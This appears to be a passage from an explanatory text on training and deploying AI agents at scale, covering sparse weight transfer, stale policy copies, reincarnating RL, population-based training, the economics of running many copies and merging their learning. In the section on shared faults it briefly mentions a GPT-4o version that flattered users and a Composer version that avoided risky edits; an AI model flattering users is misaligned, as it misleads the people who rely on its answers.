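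Most of those 62 gigabytes were probably unnecessary. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that an update leaves about 99% of the copies' weights unchanged. The trainer stores each weight precisely, but the copies use a rounded version that is accurate only to about one part in 256. A weight of 0.01 has to move by roughly 0.00004 before its rounded value changes, and a typical update moves it by 0.000003, so the change takes about 13 updates in the same direction. The trainer keeps the small changes in its precise weights and sends only the rounded values that differ. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut each transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes, and the copies ended up with exactly the same weights as they would have after a full transfer.

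*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar hundredfold reduction. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) adds that an update can still need substantial resources even when the file is small, since several of these methods store a complete older copy to identify what has changed. Within a data centre, the transfer is fast anyway. *When Shards Fly* (2026) describes a system that updates all copies of a 30-billion-parameter model in just over a second, compared with about seven seconds for the standard method.

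### The cost of stale copies

Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested delays of up to four steps on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and its reward rose as fast as with no delay. Longer delays do more harm. In *GAC* (2026), Qwen3-8B trained on answers from weights 16 steps old scored 4 to 5 points below a model trained without delay, even with established corrections for old data. A new correction brought it to 53.7%, compared with 53.8% without delay. With a delay of 32 steps, plain GRPO collapsed.

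The number of steps is only half of the problem, because a copy that is ten tiny updates behind may be closer to the current policy than one that is two large updates behind. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both the number of updates S between deliveries of new weights and the learning rate η, which sets the size of each update. The largest learning rate that stayed stable was roughly

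η_max ≈ constant / S

If training is stable up to a learning rate of 0.000004 with new weights every 8 updates, the limit is about 0.000001 with new weights every 32 updates. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. A lower rate may therefore only postpone the collapse, and a long rise in reward doesn't prove that a run is stable. These results are for plain GRPO on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the limit differs between models. INTELLECT-2 used a learning rate of 0.0000003, a tenth of the rate in Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, which may be one reason its training stayed stable despite its delay.

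Long episodes cause another difficulty, since new weights may arrive while an agent is still working. For the successor model, *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weights in the middle of the episode, so one attempt could come from several successive snapshots. The trainer discarded attempts that involved too many. *Olmo 3* (2025) also swaps weights partway and lets the model continue with the working memory that the old weights produced. It reports up to four times as much output from the same hardware, with no loss of accuracy. The unchanged accuracy is not so surprising if consecutive snapshots differ as little as Miahi and Belilovsky found.

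*Motif 3* (2026) describes a stricter rule that discards any episode more than one step old. But *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that rejecting episodes by age may discard harder problems more often, because they take longer to finish. If an agent were training on office tasks, such a rule would keep nearly all the room bookings and discard many of the long expense claims, which the agent most needs to practice.

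### Starting from an old agent

*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers waste a lot of computation by training every new agent from scratch. In the main example, Agarwal and colleagues loaded the saved weights and episodes of DQN, DeepMind's early Atari agent, which had already trained for 200 million frames per game. They switched to the Adam optimiser, lowered the learning rate, and trained it for another 20 million frames. On ten games, it matched a DQN trained from scratch with Adam for 400 million frames. The extra training took a few hours on one graphics processor, while training from scratch took a week.

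Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a 20-fold smaller budget, which is correct for someone who already has the old agent, such as a company that downloads a snapshot. A laboratory that trained both versions also used the first 200 million frames, so its total is 220 million instead of 400 million, a 45% reduction.

Loading old weights only works if the new network has the same structure. To move a skill into a different network, Agarwal and colleagues use the old policy π_old as a teacher. The new network π minimises

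L = L_Q − λ Σ_a π_old(a | s) log π(a | s)

L_Q is the ordinary Q-learning error, and the second term is smallest when the new policy matches the old one. The network trains first on the old agent's stored episodes and then on its own. During the second stage, λ shrinks to 0, which lets the new policy surpass its teacher. A larger and more modern Atari network trained this way surpassed its teacher within 5 million frames. The same network without a teacher needed 50 million extra frames to catch up.

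The saving was larger for an agent that steers balloons through the stratosphere by changing altitude to find the right wind. That agent, Perciatelli, had trained for 40 days on many machines. New agents trained from scratch for 10 to 12 hours couldn't match it, but one that used Perciatelli as a teacher outperformed it after the same 10 to 12 hours. Continuing to train Perciatelli worked best.

An old snapshot can also be a poor starting point for further training. When Agarwal and colleagues kept training an agent that controlled a simulated humanoid, it eventually got worse, possibly through the same loss of plasticity that Dohare and Sutton found. Jaghouar and colleagues found QwQ-32B harder to keep stable during training than another model built on the same pretrained network. They suspect QwQ's earlier reinforcement learning was the cause. If so, each further round of training could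 be harder than the last. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a new agent may inherit the old one's biases and undesirable behavior.

### Copying the better learners

Population-based training, which DeepMind used for DMLab-30 and XLand, copies snapshots within a single experiment. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained between 10 and 80 agents in parallel, each with its own learning rate and other settings. Periodically, an agent whose recent scores are in the bottom 20% replaces its weights and settings with those of a random agent from the top 20%. It then multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2 and continues training. This lets the settings change during training, which a search for one fixed set of values doesn't allow.

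Experiments compared agents that copied each other's weights and settings with an equal number of agents that had random settings and never copied each other. Copying raised the best agent's average score from 93% to 106% of the human level on 15 DeepMind Lab levels, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. Copying only the weights or only the settings helped less than copying both.

Jaderberg and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the spread of lucky discoveries. If one agent out of forty happens to find the key in Montezuma's Revenge, the worst-performing agents can soon copy its weights and continue training from there, so they don't each have to find the key. But forty agents also use forty times as much experience as one, and populations of ten or fewer gave erratic results.

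Population based training is greedy because it favours agents that score well now. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-designed schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training before lowering it. Agents that lower it early can score better for a while, so the population copies them and may finish with a worse result.

### Train once, deploy many

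Unlike a human accountant, a trained accounting agent can be copied any number of times, so it is reasonable to spend far more on training a model than anyone would spend on training a person. In 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, built a simple economic model based on this observation.

Let T be the computation that goes into training, I the computation for running copies, and f(T, I) the amount of useful work they do. The model makes two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies do twice as much work, so f is proportional to I. The second is that developers can exchange one kind of computation for the other. A model with less training can often do equally well if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts, so for any factor x

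f(T, I) = f(T/x, I x^c)

Here c measures how much extra running computation makes up for less training. Setting x = T gives f(1, I T^c), and since f is proportional to I,

f(T, I) ∝ I T^c

If the developer doubles its supply of chips and uses them for both purposes, output grows by a factor of 2 × 2^c. That factor is 4 if c is 1, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate, and about 2.8 if c is 0.5. The estimate of c is quite uncertain, but output more than doubles for any value above 0.

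Erdil and Besiroglu say the exchange works only over a few orders of magnitude, and that at some point more training no longer improves the work. They also assume stable prices, but if agents could file ten times as many expense claims, the price of filing one would fall, and no company has ten times as many claims to file. The assumption about copies is also doubtful for some work, because a thousand copies that can process a thousand separate claims still can't finish one long negotiation a thousand times faster.

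A rough calculation shows how many copies a developer could run. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and generating one token takes about 2N. Suppose a cluster trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. It performs 6N × 15 trillion = 90N trillion operations, and in the next 100 days the same number of operations could generate

90N trillion / 2N = 45 trillion tokens

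N cancels out, so the answer doesn't depend on the model's size. A hundred days contain 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster can generate about 5.2 million tokens a second. If each copy generates 50 tokens a second, the cluster can run about 104,000 copies continuously.

This is an upper bound. Processors usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training, because they spend much of their time fetching weights and each user's working memory. Agents also read, and reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one. An agent that reads nine new tokens of emails and web pages for each one it writes would cut the number to about 10,400 copies, and long histories would reduce it further. The calculation also leaves no computing power for training the next model.

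A server loads the weights once and uses them for many customers at the same time, with a separate working memory for each, so these 104,000 copies don't need separate files. Nearly all the expense is in running the model, since copying the file costs almost nothing.

### Faults that every copy shares

A snapshot contains nothing learned after its developers saved it. If the accounts department moves the receipt field on a form in June, every copy of a policy saved in March has to learn the new location separately.

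Copies also share their mistakes. Suppose a thousand clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new form. About ten will get it wrong, and almost certainly no more than thirty. Now suppose a thousand offices use the same snapshot, which has a 1% chance of misreading the form. The expected number of errors is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a thousand. A second copy is of little use for checking the first, because it probably misreads the form too. Some slips will differ between copies, since a policy chooses its actions partly at random, but all the copies will misinterpret a field in the same way.

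On the other hand, one corrected snapshot can fix all thousand offices if the developer can deliver it, which depends on how the developer distributed the first one. Cursor's users reach Composer through the company's own service, so Cursor could quickly replace the 2026 version that avoided risky edits. OpenAI could likewise withdraw the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. The same control is a disadvantage for customers who depend on a version that the developer retires.

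DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V4 in 2026, so customers can run the model on their own machines and train it further. DeepSeek can release a better version, but it can't delete the copies people have downloaded, and a fault in them will last as long as anyone uses them. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-3 and Amazon's Rufus-Air both started from the published weights of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, so neither company had to pretrain a base model itself. If that base model has a hidden fault, both models may have inherited it.

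### Pooling what the copies learn

A thousand deployed copies process far more expense forms than any training run, so it would be wasteful for each to learn alone. Cursor avoids this by training a single set of weights on all its users' reactions. Pooling data this way requires customers to share what happens in their offices, and a company may not want its bank records in a common training set.

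The alternative is to let each copy train where it is and then combine the weights. Copies that train separately drift apart, and one remedy is to combine them often. In a method called DiLoCo, several trainers start from the same weights θ, and each makes H updates on its own data. Trainer r then reports its total change Δ_r, and all of them restart from

θ + α × (average of the Δ_r)

where α sets the size of the shared step. (The full method also carries over part of the previous step.) If one trainer has moved a weight from 1.00 to 1.06 and another has moved it to 0.98, the average change is +0.02, and with α = 1 both continue from 1.02.

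Miahi and Belilovsky believe they are the first to show that this works for reinforcement learning with language models. They also reduced the traffic with the same rounding test they used for sending out weights. Each trainer sends only the changes large enough to alter a rounded weight and saves the rest for the next round. On mathematics problems, this matched ordinary DiLoCo with four models. In the largest test, it sent less than a seventeenth as much data as DiLoCo and less than a hundredth as much as trainers that share every update.

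In that test, the trainers worked separately for only eight updates at a time, all on the same kind of problem. Office copies might train for weeks on different software, with different rules about what counts as a valid claim. In 2025, Jaghouar and colleagues still considered it an open question whether developers could merge models trained on separate kinds of reasoning. Since then, merging has worked fairly well for specialist models that one laboratory trained from the same base with reliable verifiers. Customers' copies would learn from noisier rewards, and merging them could spread a bad habit from one office's faulty approval process to every other office's copy.
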